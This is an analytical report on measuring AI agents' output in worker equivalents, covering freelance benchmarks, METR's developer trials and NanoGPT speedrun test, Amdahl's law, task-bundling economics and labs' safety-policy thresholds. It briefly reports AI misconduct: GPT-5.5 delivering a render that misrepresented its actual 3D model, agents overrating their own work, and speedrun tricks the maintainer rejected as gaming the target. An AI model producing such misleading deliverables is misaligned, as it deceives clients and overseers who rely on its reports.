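GPT-5.5 therefore matches or beats professionals on 84.9% of GDPval's tasks but only 6.3% of these projects. The type of work probably explains much of the gap. GDPval's tasks include all the necessary context and often end in a document or spreadsheet, while many of the freelance projects require 3D models, video or audio. A count of accepted hours could differ more than tenfold depending on which benchmark the success rate comes from.

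The agents can still be worth using despite their low success rates. For a median project, Fable 5 breaks even if briefing and checking it take 1.8 hours, and GPT-5.5 breaks even if they take 43 minutes. In an earlier analysis, Scale Labs found that 17.6% of failed projects had technical problems such as corrupt or empty files, which a client would notice in seconds. Other failures take longer to find. When asked for floor plans and renders of a redesigned bathroom, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce a convincing picture that didn't match its crude 3D model. A client would have to open the model to notice the mismatch.

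Both benchmarks still leave out much of what professionals do. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect models that do better on them to be more useful in practice, but point out that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. A high score wouldn't mean that AI could do a whole job. GPT-5's results got worse when Patwardhan and colleagues shortened GDPval's instructions so that the model had to work out more of the context itself.

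These scores are also for models that their makers have since replaced. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives no GDPval score for that model. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* offers a more recent comparison on 122 long professional tasks with checkable outcomes. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest pass rate, at 45.9%, and GPT-6 Astra passes 42.6%.

Success rates will need regular updating, though AI's improvement may be steady rather than sudden. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers, who judged AI's work on more than 6,000 text-based job tasks. They found mostly steady improvement across many tasks at once.

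### METR's developer trials

Researchers can measure net time directly in a controlled trial instead of estimating p and c. In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which experienced open-source developers proposed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), so overhead exceeded the work saved by about a fifth of h. The developers believed AI was making them faster, overestimating its benefit by about 40 percentage points.

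This result is out of date, since the tools are from before June 2025. METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the ten developers who had also been in the first trial, and 4% less for the 47 new ones. Both confidence intervals included zero effect.

METR thinks the true gains were probably larger, because the trial missed many of the people and tasks that benefit most from AI. Some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI, and cutting participants' pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made refusals more common. Between 30% and 50% of participants left out some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI.

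Another developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. Leaving out even one such task can greatly lower the measured saving. If AI saves 4% on nine 2-hour tasks, they take 17.3 hours instead of 18. Adding one 20-hour task that AI cuts to 2 hours makes the total 19.3 hours instead of 38, a saving of 49%.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) looked for signs of this in the tasks that developers did submit. AI reduced task time by an estimated 6% overall and 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a large benefit. The developer who gained most worked about 25% faster. The tasks that developers withheld could have shown even larger gains.

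Agents also made it harder to measure how long a task took. A developer might start an agent at 9:00, work on something else until noon and then spend half an hour checking the result. The task took 3.5 hours by the clock but little more than half an hour of the developer's attention.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models seem to speed developers up, but that this kind of trial can no longer reliably measure by how much. METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, fixed tasks that everyone does, and trials in which each developer uses AI for everything or for nothing.

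### Speed and value

Surveys avoid some of these problems but rely on people's own estimates. In a survey published in May 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how AI had changed the speed and value of their work. The median respondent reported doing tasks three times as fast with AI. Estimates of the change in value were lower, with medians of 1.4 to 2 times depending on how METR worded the question.

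The gap probably comes partly from low-value tasks that people would have skipped without AI, like those in METR's study of agent transcripts.

One question came close to asking for a number of digital workers. It asked how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, the team would have to hire as a replacement. METR expected higher answers to this than to the other value questions, because dividing one person's work among several people is inefficient, but it found no clear sign that the answers were higher.

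If a worker with AI produces 1.4 to 2 times as much value, the AI adds the equivalent of 0.4 to 1 worker. A calculation based on the threefold speedup would give two workers.

Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who know how badly the developers in the first trial misjudged their speed, reported the smallest gains of any group. Two respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value had public work that METR could examine, and METR concluded that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI.

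Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, reached a similar figure from the amount of code people produce. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of the job, so Kwa estimates that a typical researcher's output there rose less than eightfold, but still more than doubled. Others at METR disagree with this estimate, which assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before. If agents write twice as many lines to do the same thing, the eightfold increase in code amounts to a fourfold increase in work done.

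### A rehearsal with stronger agents

Kwa also organized an exercise, published in March 2026, to see how METR might work with far more capable agents. A manager and two researchers spent two hours acting out two working days. They kept their real priorities and pretended that the world was unchanged except that they had agents with a time horizon of 200 hours, about 17 times that of the best models then available.

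Most participants thought they would get 3 to 5 times as much done as with the existing tools. Using the lower figure, Kwa calculates that productivity would grow roughly as the time horizon to the power of 0.39, so doubling the time horizon would raise productivity by about 31%. Kwa warns against putting much weight on these numbers, since optimism could have inflated them and other teams would get different results.

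The participants' descriptions of their work are more informative. They said agents carried out ideas almost as soon as someone thought of them, so people spent most of their time understanding the results. When a task was near the limit of the agents' abilities, people spent that time checking the work instead. Overnight, the agents could do perhaps 200 hours of human work, but only on suitable tasks, such as optimizing a well-defined metric. People could easily run several ideas at once but had trouble keeping track of them.

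Kwa sketched a future research project that would take 42 days but need only about 8 hours of agent work. Agents would build the experiment software in 3 hours, a job that would have taken people at least two weeks in 2024. Much of the remaining time would go to running experiments, having contractors check tasks and waiting for managers' comments. An outside AI company would also take 14 days to review the findings.

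In human-equivalent hours, the agents' work on the software would count as at least 80 hours. But the project would finish only 3 hours sooner if they built the software instantly. The researchers could work on other projects while they waited, until switching between projects became too disruptive.

### How many agents can one person direct?

Suppose an agent works for 4 hours on a task and then needs half an hour of a person's time before it can start the next. One person can keep nine such agents busy, because each needs attention once every 4.5 hours. Together they complete 16 tasks in an eight-hour day. A tenth agent would add nothing, since the person has no time left for it. If the agents became four times as fast, three would fill the person's day, and the total would still be 16 tasks.

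This assumes that switching between agents takes no time. The table shows what happens if, for each additional agent, the person spends three more minutes on each task remembering what that agent was doing.

| Agents | Human time per task | Tasks per day | Tasks per day if switching is free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 36 minutes | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| 6 | 45 minutes | 10.1 | 10.7 |
| 9 | 54 minutes | 8.9 | 16 |
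| 12 | 63 minutes | 7.6 | 16 |

In this example, going from 6 agents to 12 reduces finished work by a quarter, so the number of agents open on someone's screen can be a misleading measure of output. The study of *ParallelPilot* (2026), a tool for directing several coding agents, separates the largest number of agents that people run at once from the number they feel comfortable supervising. It also covers the effort of tracking agents and switching between them.

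Redoing failed work lowers the limit further. If one person handles both the overhead and the failures, then no matter how many agents are available, the person and the agents together can do the work of at most

h ÷ (c + (1 − p)h) people

For 4-hour tasks with half an hour of overhead each, that is 2.4 people at a 70% success rate, 5.7 at 95% and 8 at 100%. Once the person's day is full, making the agents more reliable raises output far more than adding agents.

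Economists have long studied a similar limit on how many people a manager can supervise, known as the *span of control*. Fourie (2026), in *AI and the Research Team*, models a laboratory whose leader has a fixed amount of attention to divide among projects. If the leader divides it in the best way, total output is

output = C^(1−β) × X^β

where C is the leader's ability to judge research, X is the total amount of work that other people and AI carry out, and β is between 0 and 1. At Fourie's benchmark of 0.6, ten times as much work yields about four times as much output. Fourie also considers values from 0.4 to 0.8, which would make it 2.5 to 6.3 times. The value of β is an assumption, so the model explains why returns diminish but doesn't show how quickly.

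People can also supervise more agents by checking each one less, which lowers c in the formula for net hours but raises u. Tom Cunningham, who took part in METR's exercise, compared the experience to leading a research lab. Lab leaders often have no time to follow detailed arguments. The people under them therefore have little reason to check those arguments, and the lab can end up publishing superficial papers. Cunningham was less worried about agents, because other agents can check their work cheaply.

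### Do AI reviewers remove the limit?

AI reviewers can improve the work before a person sees it. In the latest tests on the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety had a second agent inspect each project as a demanding client would and send it back for changes. This improved the results because the first agent tended to be too optimistic about its own work.

AI reviewers were much less reliable at deciding whether a client would accept the finished work. The Center for AI Safety adjusted an AI judge until its pass rate for earlier models matched that of human evaluators, then used it on two newer models. The AI judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human evaluators passed 6.3%. For Opus 4.8, the rates were 18.8% and 8.3%. The human evaluators had therefore rejected at least 65% of the GPT-5.5 projects that the AI judge passed.

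The judge had some of the same weaknesses as the agents it judged. For instance, to detect GPT-5.5's fake picture, it would have had to open the 3D project and inspect the shapes, and current agents are poor at operating that kind of software. But it ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could still help a company decide which agent to use.

An AI reviewer that misses some failures can still be worth using. Suppose 30 out of 100 of the 4-hour tasks above fail. If a person spends half an hour checking each task and catches every failure, the net saving is 230 hours. If an AI reviewer cuts the person's time to 10 minutes per task but catches only 27 failures, the saving rises to 263 hours, minus any loss from the three it misses. Using the AI reviewer is better if each missed failure loses less than about 11 hours beyond the time needed to redo the task. That may be true of internal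 charts, but probably not of medical advice.

The company also has to know how many failures the AI reviewer misses. In this example, the AI reviewer approves 73 tasks, three of them wrongly. If a person carefully rechecks seven of the 73, there is about a 74% chance that the seven will include none of the wrongly approved tasks. Small samples often miss rare errors, so a company may need to recheck hundreds of tasks before it can rely on the AI reviewer, and do so again when it changes the model or the type of work. Supervision then takes fewer hours per task, but more of those hours go to testing the reviewer.

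*No Last Mile* (Ansari, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) argues that some of this work will always remain. In its model, people's evaluations, audits and handling of unusual cases build up knowledge that makes AI reliable. This knowledge loses value as tasks, standards and software change, so people have to keep renewing it. The paper estimates that this would occupy 5% to 7% of all labor in the long run.

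The result depends on the assumption that only people can renew the stock. AI systems already do some evaluation, and if they learned to do all of it as well as people, the model would no longer imply a permanent need for human labor.

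## Which tasks must AI do before it equals a full-time worker?

A full-time job consists of many tasks. O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, lists an average of 18.5 tasks per occupation, according to Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*. If an AI system is far better than people at some of a job's tasks but can't do others, no single number of workers describes the system.

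For example, suppose a building surveyor spends half the week inspecting sites and half writing reports. An AI system writes the reports 100 times as fast but can't visit a site. If a firm has a backlog of unwritten reports, the AI clears it as quickly as 100 surveyors would. If the firm has ten surveyors and no backlog, the AI frees them to spend all week on site and carry out twice as many surveys, so it adds the work of ten people. If the firm has no surveyors and no backlog, the AI adds nothing because there are no inspections to write up.

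### Amdahl's law

In the surveyors' firm, site inspection is a *bottleneck task*, meaning a task that AI can't speed up and that limits how fast people can finish the whole job. The computer scientist Gene Amdahl described the same limit for computers that can speed up only part of a program. If f is the share of the original working time that AI accelerates, and s is how many times faster that part becomes, then

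total speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s)

For the surveyor, f is 0.5 and s is 100, so the total speed-up is 1.98. However large s becomes, the total can't exceed 1 ÷ (1 − f), which is 2.

| Share of the job accelerated | 4 times faster | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 2.5 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 3.5 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 3.9 | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

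If AI does half of a job ten times faster, making that half another ten times faster raises the total speed-up by only 9%. Extending the original tenfold acceleration to 95% of the job instead nearly quadruples the total speed-up. A headcount based on tokens or running time would grow tenfold in the first case and might barely change in the second.

### The same AI as 1.5 workers or 0.6

METR gives an example of why a large time savings factor on coding doesn't carry over to the whole job. In it, a researcher codes for 4 hours a day and attends meetings for 4, and AI makes the coding four times as fast.

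If the researcher keeps dividing the day in the same way, the 4 hours of coding produce what used to take 16. Adding the 4 hours of meetings gives 20 hours of work by the old standard, which is METR's figure of 2.5 times as much as before.

But the job may need coding and meetings in fixed proportions, for instance because the team has to discuss every feature before anyone builds it. Work that used to take a full 8-hour day then takes 5 hours, 1 of coding and 4 of meetings, so the researcher can do 8 ÷ 5 = 1.6 times as much. The researcher now spends 1.6 hours of each day coding and 6.4 hours in meetings.

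The same AI therefore counts as either 1.5 or 0.6 extra workers. It could also count as none if the job needs coding and meetings in fixed proportions but the researcher still spends half the day coding, because the extra code adds no output without more meetings.

| What the job needs | Coding and meetings per day | Work in old hours | Finished output | Extra workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any mix of the two | 4 and 4 hours | 20 | 2.5× | 1.5 |
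| Fixed proportions | 1.6 and 6.4 hours | 12.8 | 1.6× | 0.6 |
| Fixed proportions | 4 and 4 hours | 20 | 1× | 0 |

The top and bottom rows both come to 20 human-equivalent hours, so an analyst can't tell them apart without knowing how much of the code the company ends up using.

An index that combines speed-ups from different tasks runs into the same problem when someone has to choose its weights. With the hours people worked before they had AI, coding and meetings each get a weight of one half, and the average of 4 and 1 is 2.5. With the hours from the new fixed-proportions day, coding gets a weight of 20% and meetings 80%:

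0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.6

Old weights therefore overstate the gain whenever people shift their time towards the bottleneck. The result also depends on whether the weights are based on tasks or hours. Suppose AI can do 15 of a job's 20 tasks, but those 15 take only 40% of the working hours. The AI would count as 0.75 of a worker in an index based on tasks, but 0.4 in one based on hours.

### Counting digital workers task by task

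Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI could affect the world economy, has a separate number of digital workers for each task:

digital workers on a task = computing power used on it ÷ computing power needed to match one person at it

The computation needed per digital worker rises exponentially with the difficulty of the task. It rises further for tasks at the edge of what AI can do, where the model must compensate for too little training by using more computation each time it runs. Chips that supply 1,000 digital workers for an easy task might supply ten for a task that needs 100 times as much computation, and none for a task beyond the AI's abilities.

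Within a task, GATE adds people and digital workers together, just like the simple formula L = H + D. Across tasks, it combines them in a way that gives the most weight to tasks with the fewest workers:

T = (average of Tᵢ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here Tᵢ is the number of human and digital workers on task i, and ρ is a negative number that sets how badly a shortage on one task holds back the rest. The more negative ρ is, the closer the economy comes to needing all tasks in fixed proportions.

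Suppose an economy has 100 people spread evenly over ten equally important tasks, and ρ is −1. AI learns to do five of the tasks, and its owners run 500 digital workers, 100 on each. If all the people move to the other five tasks, each of those has 20 workers. The formula then gives an average of 33.3 workers per task, so the economy produces as much as 333 people would without AI. The digital workers have added the equivalent of 233 people. If the people can't change tasks, the digital workers add the equivalent of only 83.

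Doubling the number of digital workers to 1,000 would add the equivalent of just 30 people, even if workers can move freely. If the AI instead learned a sixth task, and its owners spread the original 500 digital workers over all six, it would add the equivalent of 98 people.

GATE can assume either that people move freely between tasks or that they can't move at all. Free movement is the default, which Epoch AI thinks could make the model's estimates relatively aggressive. Epoch AI describes the assumption of no movement as extremely conservative. The model also treats all tasks as equally important and keeps the list of tasks fixed, so it leaves out any new tasks that AI creates for people. The results depend heavily on the value of ρ, and the −1 in this example is only an illustration.

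### Jobs whose tasks depend on one another

Economists disagree about how strongly tasks depend on one another. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a standard model in which a firm must complete every task to produce one unit of output, which matches the 1.6× case. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, allow a little more flexibility, but tasks in their model are still "weak links", so if machines supplied an infinite amount of every task but one, total output would equal the output of the remaining task.

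Jones and Tonetti tested this against US history. They estimate that 87% of the productivity growth in private business from 1950 to 2023 would not have happened if firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, even if machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did. This fits the GATE example, in which learning another task helped more than adding digital workers. The estimate is rough because Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to identify which tasks firms had automated in each year, an approach they call a "heroic measurement".

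Their forecasts also depend on how quickly machines take over new tasks. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, growth explodes around 2060, once machines have taken over the last weak links. Both scenarios are based on past rates of automation, so neither covers AI that learns most of the remaining tasks within a few years.

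*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives an example of a weak link. Computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Jones adds that weak links may delay AI's benefits but make its dangers arrive sooner, because someone who wants to cause harm needs to break only one link. An AI that is superhuman at software but poor at everything else might be of little use as a general worker and still help a criminal hack the financial system.

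Other economists focus on quality. In an "O-ring" model, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, the quality of a whole job is the quality of each of its tasks multiplied together. A person who does each of ten tasks at 90% quality does the job at 0.9^10, or 35%. Suppose an AI does nine of the tasks at 99% and the tenth at 30%. Its average across tasks is 92%, above the person's 90%, but it does the job at only 27%. If the person takes over the tenth task, the job's quality rises to 82%.

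Gans and Goldfarb, in *O-Ring Automation*, add that a person with fewer tasks can spend more time on each. If the extra time raises the quality of the tenth task from 90% to 99%, the quality of the whole job reaches 90%. Automating one task therefore changes the value of automating the others, and a firm may do best to automate several at once or none. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that indices that add up the automation risk of separate tasks overstate how many people AI will displace.

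The time AI saves a worker also depends on the order of the tasks. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a job as a sequence of steps in which AI can carry out several neighboring steps as a "chain" before anyone looks at the result. Suppose a job has six one-hour steps, AI can do three of them, and each handover to the AI takes half an hour of a person's time. The person needs 3.5 hours if the AI's three steps are next to one another, and 4.5 hours if they alternate with human steps.

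A firm may even give AI a step that a person does better. If AI can do five steps in a row but its mistakes on the middle one take 20 minutes to fix, leaving that step to AI is cheaper than having a person spend an hour on it and adding another handover. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026), a review of measures of how much of each job AI could do, also argues that scoring tasks as if they were independent leads to errors about which jobs are at risk. It suggests adding information about how tasks connect, which researchers could start collecting from job postings and workflow studies.

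AI can also do part of a single task. Li and colleagues surveyed 3,778 experts on how accurate AI would have to be at 420 tasks that involve interpreting images. Good accuracy is often cheap, but nearly perfect accuracy can cost orders of magnitude more, so firms often do best to let AI handle the easy cases and keep people for the rest. For a single firm, AI was worth using for work that accounts for only about 11% of the pay for these tasks, and most of the savings came from partial automation. That percentage would be much higher if many firms split the cost of one system. It may not apply to language models, which need less custom training for each task.

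Finally, firms can change which tasks they bundle into a job. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, shows that AI can lead a firm to do this without automating any tasks, just by making it easier to pass work from one person to another. The surveyors' firm, for example, could hire people who only inspect sites. An AI that writes reports would then add nothing to their output, although it could replace the whole job of someone who only writes reports.

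### Does AI 2027 bet against Amdahl's law?

Bottlenecks matter most in forecasts where AI speeds up research enormously. AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025, assumes that AI research goes 5 times as fast once there is a "superhuman coder" and up to 2,000 times as fast with superintelligence. In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Steve Newman objected that such speed-ups are possible only if AI accelerates nearly every detail of the work.

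Under Amdahl's law, AI could leave only a little of the work at human speed. The table shows the most it could leave if the tasks it accelerates took no time.

| Milestone | Speed-up in AI 2027 | Share left at human speed | Hours in a 2,080-hour year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5× | 20% | 416 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25× | 4% | 83 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250× | 0.4% | 8 |
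| Superintelligence | 2,000× | 0.05% | 1 |

Newman pointed out that developing a model involves much more than writing code and running experiments. People also collect and clean data, design evaluations, manage training runs and test for safety. Some of these tasks will probably be harder for AI than others.

AI 2027 had already given a partial answer, that AI can reduce the amount of bottleneck work. Suppose researchers spend half their time running experiments and AI can't speed that up. Amdahl's law then limits the overall speedup to a factor of 2. But if AI chooses experiments well enough that researchers need only a third as many, the limit rises to 6. Newman accepted that this could happen but doubted that every bottleneck would be so easy to avoid. Choosing good experiments is also an advanced skill, which AI may acquire late.

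Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, went further in a reply that Newman quotes in *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*. Greenblatt takes each milestone to set a requirement for the AI's weakest relevant skill. On this reading, a superhuman AI researcher has to outperform human researchers even at the task that would otherwise hold up the work, so it probably has to be better than people at nearly everything except vision. Newman had taken the term to mean an AI that is superhuman at what people with the job title "AI researcher" do. After the exchange, he withdrew the claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress once AI reaches each milestone.

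That was a reasonable concession. If AI only equals people at its weakest task but works 30 times as fast, it still finishes that task 30 times sooner, though waiting for experiments to run is a separate limit. But the broad definition makes the milestones harder to reach, and Newman shifted his doubts to that difficulty. An AI that could do 95% of AI research at enormous speed, in millions of copies, would not be a superhuman AI researcher under this definition, and the remaining 5% would limit the speed-up to a factor of 20.

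The evidence from 2026 looks more like Newman's picture of uneven progress. Anthropic's staff merge eight times as much code as before, but the company judged its model Mythos 5.1 to be well below its human researchers and engineers. AI also did badly at designing evaluations for METR, one of the activities on Newman's list.

This unevenness might not last. Eli Lifland, who worked on AI 2027's forecasts, argues that coding projects that take people months are vague and hard to check along the way. An AI that mastered them would probably have learned to handle other vague work too, so its weaker skills could catch up at about the same time. If Lifland is right, headcounts will overstate AI's contribution for a while and then quickly become much more accurate.

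### Worker equivalents in safety policies

AI companies have used similar comparisons to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set a threshold for AI that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to describe the main risks of the model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them.

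To meet that threshold, a model would have to do everything such a researcher does, including learning how a project works and noticing when a result looks wrong. An AI that did 19 of the researcher's 20 tasks faster than anyone else wouldn't qualify, although it might speed up research far more than one junior employee could.

In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. But it said this conclusion was getting harder to reach with confidence and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Later that month it rewrote the policy and dropped the entry-level comparison.

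Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, gives two ways to cross the new threshold. The first is that the company's models can "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than about five times the cost. The second is that AI progress reaches twice its normal rate and automated research is a plausible cause of much of the increase.

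Replacing the entire research staff is a much stricter condition than replacing one junior researcher. If AI could do the work of 490 out of 500 researchers but still needed the other ten, it wouldn't meet this condition. It might still meet the condition about the pace of progress, which doesn't involve counting workers.

In Anthropic's example of doubled progress, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and a threefold improvement in algorithms, for a combined ninefold gain. Two such years in one would bring an 81-fold gain. If computing power still grew only threefold that year, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress. Anthropic also notes that doubling researchers' productivity wouldn't necessarily double the rate of progress. To show that a model had crossed the threshold in this way, the company would need a reliable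 measure of overall capabilities and a way to separate AI's contribution from that of extra staff and chips.

Anthropic does not consider any model it has reported on to be close to fully substituting for a worker. It described Claude Opus 5 as "not close to substituting" for its researchers and engineers. It reached a similar conclusion about Claude Mythos 5, and METR's outside testing was consistent with that conclusion.

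OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has had two thresholds for AI that improves AI since April 2025. A model reaches the "High" level if its impact, compared with how OpenAI's researchers worked in 2024, equals giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant.

METR's example shows how hard it could be to apply this threshold. Suppose a human assistant codes as fast as the researcher did without AI. If the job needs coding and meetings in fixed proportions, the researcher can attend meetings for 8 hours while the assistant codes for 8, which doubles their output. The AI that makes coding four times as fast raises output only 1.6 times, so it doesn't meet the threshold. An AI that only codes could never do better than the assistant in this case, however fast it became. But if OpenAI counted the hours the work would have taken without AI, and the researcher kept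 the same schedule, the assistant would raise the total from 8 hours to 16 and the AI that makes coding four times as fast would raise it to 20, so that AI would pass.

OpenAI's "Critical" level requires either "a superhuman research-scientist agent" or a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a 2026 critique, objects that OpenAI hasn't defined a generation of improvement or said how many months are enough. It also considers a fivefold speed-up too permissive a threshold, compared with Anthropic's twofold one. By Amdahl's law, research could go twice as fast with up to half of the work still done at human speed, but five times as fast only if that share were 20% or less.

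Under the critique's proposal, OpenAI would halt when an independent body finds that a model's time horizon has passed two months. This would be easier to check than a "generational" improvement, although few people have timed tasks that long. But time horizons are measured mostly on software tasks, so a model could pass two months and still be poor at choosing research directions, or it could speed up research dangerously before reaching that threshold.

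A company could test full substitution more directly by giving AI a research program for several months and letting staff step in only when the AI gets stuck. A record of those interventions would list the AI's bottleneck tasks. If the interventions took 2% of the hours people would have needed to do the whole program without AI, AI could speed up such work at most 50-fold and would still fail Anthropic's test of replacing the entire staff.

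## Would cost or a purpose-built unit measure AI work better?

Two alternatives avoid the question of what counts as a whole worker. One compares what the same result costs from AI and from people, and the other defines a new unit for AI work. A good measure should stay the same if a company switches models but gets the same work done. Outsiders should be able to check it, and it should rise only when useful output rises.

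### The price of an hour of debugging

In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a debugging job that takes a software engineer an hour would cost $50 to $100 in wages and $1 to $10 with GPT-5. That made the AI 5 to 100 times cheaper, if it could do the job. The estimate leaves out the cost of checking the work. Six minutes of an engineer's time to review the fix would add $5 to $10, which could easily exceed the price of the tokens.

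Cost still reflects a lot that a token count leaves out. A token from a large model costs more than one from a small model, and rereading cached text costs much less than writing new text. Cost can also include the chips an agent uses to run experiments and the time people spend supervising it.

### Are agents getting more expensive per hour?

In December 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord used a METR chart to estimate what agents cost per hour of human work. The chart showed how each model's time horizon grew with the spending limit per task. Ord divided the spending limit by the time horizon, so a model that reaches a 2-hour horizon with $20 per task costs $10 an hour.

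The models' lowest hourly costs ranged from 40 cents (Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) to $40 (OpenAI's o3), compared with about $120 for human engineers. But hourly costs rose steeply as models approached the limits of their abilities. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on 2-hour tasks, and o3 reached $350 an hour. Ord saw moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially. If they were, AI might be able to do a long task years before it was worth paying AI to do it.

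A later analysis of METR's data disputes this. A model's time horizon depends partly on its successes at tasks much longer than the horizon, so the spending limit has to be high enough to pay for those. Ord's method can therefore divide the cost of a 4-hour task by a horizon of less than 2 hours. When GPT-5 succeeded at tasks of 1 to 2 hours, the median cost was only $1.29. The chart also used the prices of o1, an unusually expensive model, to estimate the costs of o3 and GPT-5.

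The later analysis found that recent models cost about 3% as much as people on tasks near the models' time horizons, and that this percentage was not trending upward. Capping AI spending at 1/32 of the human cost barely slowed progress.

This seems a better guide to the cost of a typical task. But the 3% covers only successful attempts, and models probably succeed more often on cheap tasks. If each success came with one equally expensive failure, the figure would be 6%, still far below the cost of a person. For GPT-5 on tasks of up to 2 hours, the two methods give roughly $1 and $120 an hour, although both are based on METR's tests.

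### METR's test on the NanoGPT speedrun

METR (2026) compared people and agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a problem where both could keep improving the result. Volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, they set 82 records and cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

To estimate what this progress cost, METR interviewed two leading contributors about six of their records. They had spent about 142 hours on improvements totaling 9.8%, or roughly 14 hours per 1%. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind every record from the code and discussions. Its estimates averaged 10 hours per 1%, but for the six records they were lower than the contributors' own. Multiplying by 1.58 to correct for this gives about 16 hours per 1%. At an assumed wage of $150 an hour, a 1%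 speed-up costs $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

That figure could be far too low. One contributor reported spending about 500 further hours thinking and talking about the speedrun, spread over 18 records. That is 28 hours per record, more than the average of 24 hours the two contributors reported for each of the six records. METR also left out the contributors' computing costs of $3,000 to $4,000 per person, but these add only about $280 per record, compared with $3,600 for 24 hours of labor.

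METR then gave six models, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.8, up to $10,000 each to improve on record 78. Each run lasted up to five days and had 32 H100s for experiments. METR calculated each model's *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which people and the agent would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more than people on a smaller budget and less on a larger one.

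GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 did not make training faster. Their apparent gains were random variation in training times and disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. The other four models had expenditure horizons of $600 to $3,300. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while $10,000 of human labor would be expected to make it 4% faster.

The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted only about half of GPT-5.5's speed-up and 60% of Opus 4.8's. He or she liked GPT-5.5's new way of loading data but rejected tricks such as freezing part of the model just before it reached the target. The part of Opus 4.8's improvement that the maintainer would have accepted was about 0.9%, or 14 hours of human work at METR's rate. If its run lasted the full five days, the same work would count as 15 agent-workdays by running time.

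Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, so a token count would have missed most of the resources the agents used. METR thinks that its setup encouraged wasteful experiments, but that a cheaper setup probably wouldn't have increased the agents' largest speed-up.

Running an agent twice doesn't double the gain. METR compares the work to picking apples. An agent quickly picks the ones it can reach, and a second agent of the same height finds few left that it can reach.

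The results also depend heavily on the estimate of human effort:

| Human cost of a 1% speed-up | GPT-5.5's expenditure horizon | Opus 4.8's expenditure horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $160 | $120 |
| $2,500 | $2,300 | $3,300 |
| $10,000 | $9,400 | $14,400 |

Readers can also easily mistake an expenditure horizon for the amount an agent saves. If an agent achieves a 1% speed-up for $500 and then gets stuck, its horizon is $2,500, because that is what people would charge for the same speed-up. The agent saves at most $2,000, and only if someone stops it when it has spent $500.

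The test covers agents working alone, but a person and an agent working together might do better than either alone. It also doesn't cover newer models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, as The Decoder points out. If a future model matches people at every budget, it will have no expenditure horizon, and METR would instead report what each 1% costs with that model.

### When prices change but the work doesn't

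Prices depend on what the seller wants to earn as well as on the cost of doing the work. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis says OpenAI once served GPT-4 at a loss. By 2026, the leading companies were earning far more from their models than the computing cost. Anthropic's revenue reached up to $50 million per megawatt of computing capacity, while each megawatt cost $10 million to $15 million. A comparison based on prices would therefore make GPT-4 look cheaper to run than it was and the newer models look more expensive than they are.

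A price cut, like the one for Fable 5.1's cached input, lowers the cost per task even though the model does the same work. The savings relative to human labor also depend on wages. An agent that does an hour-long job for $10 is ten times cheaper than an engineer who earns $100 an hour, but only 2.5 times cheaper than one who earns $25.

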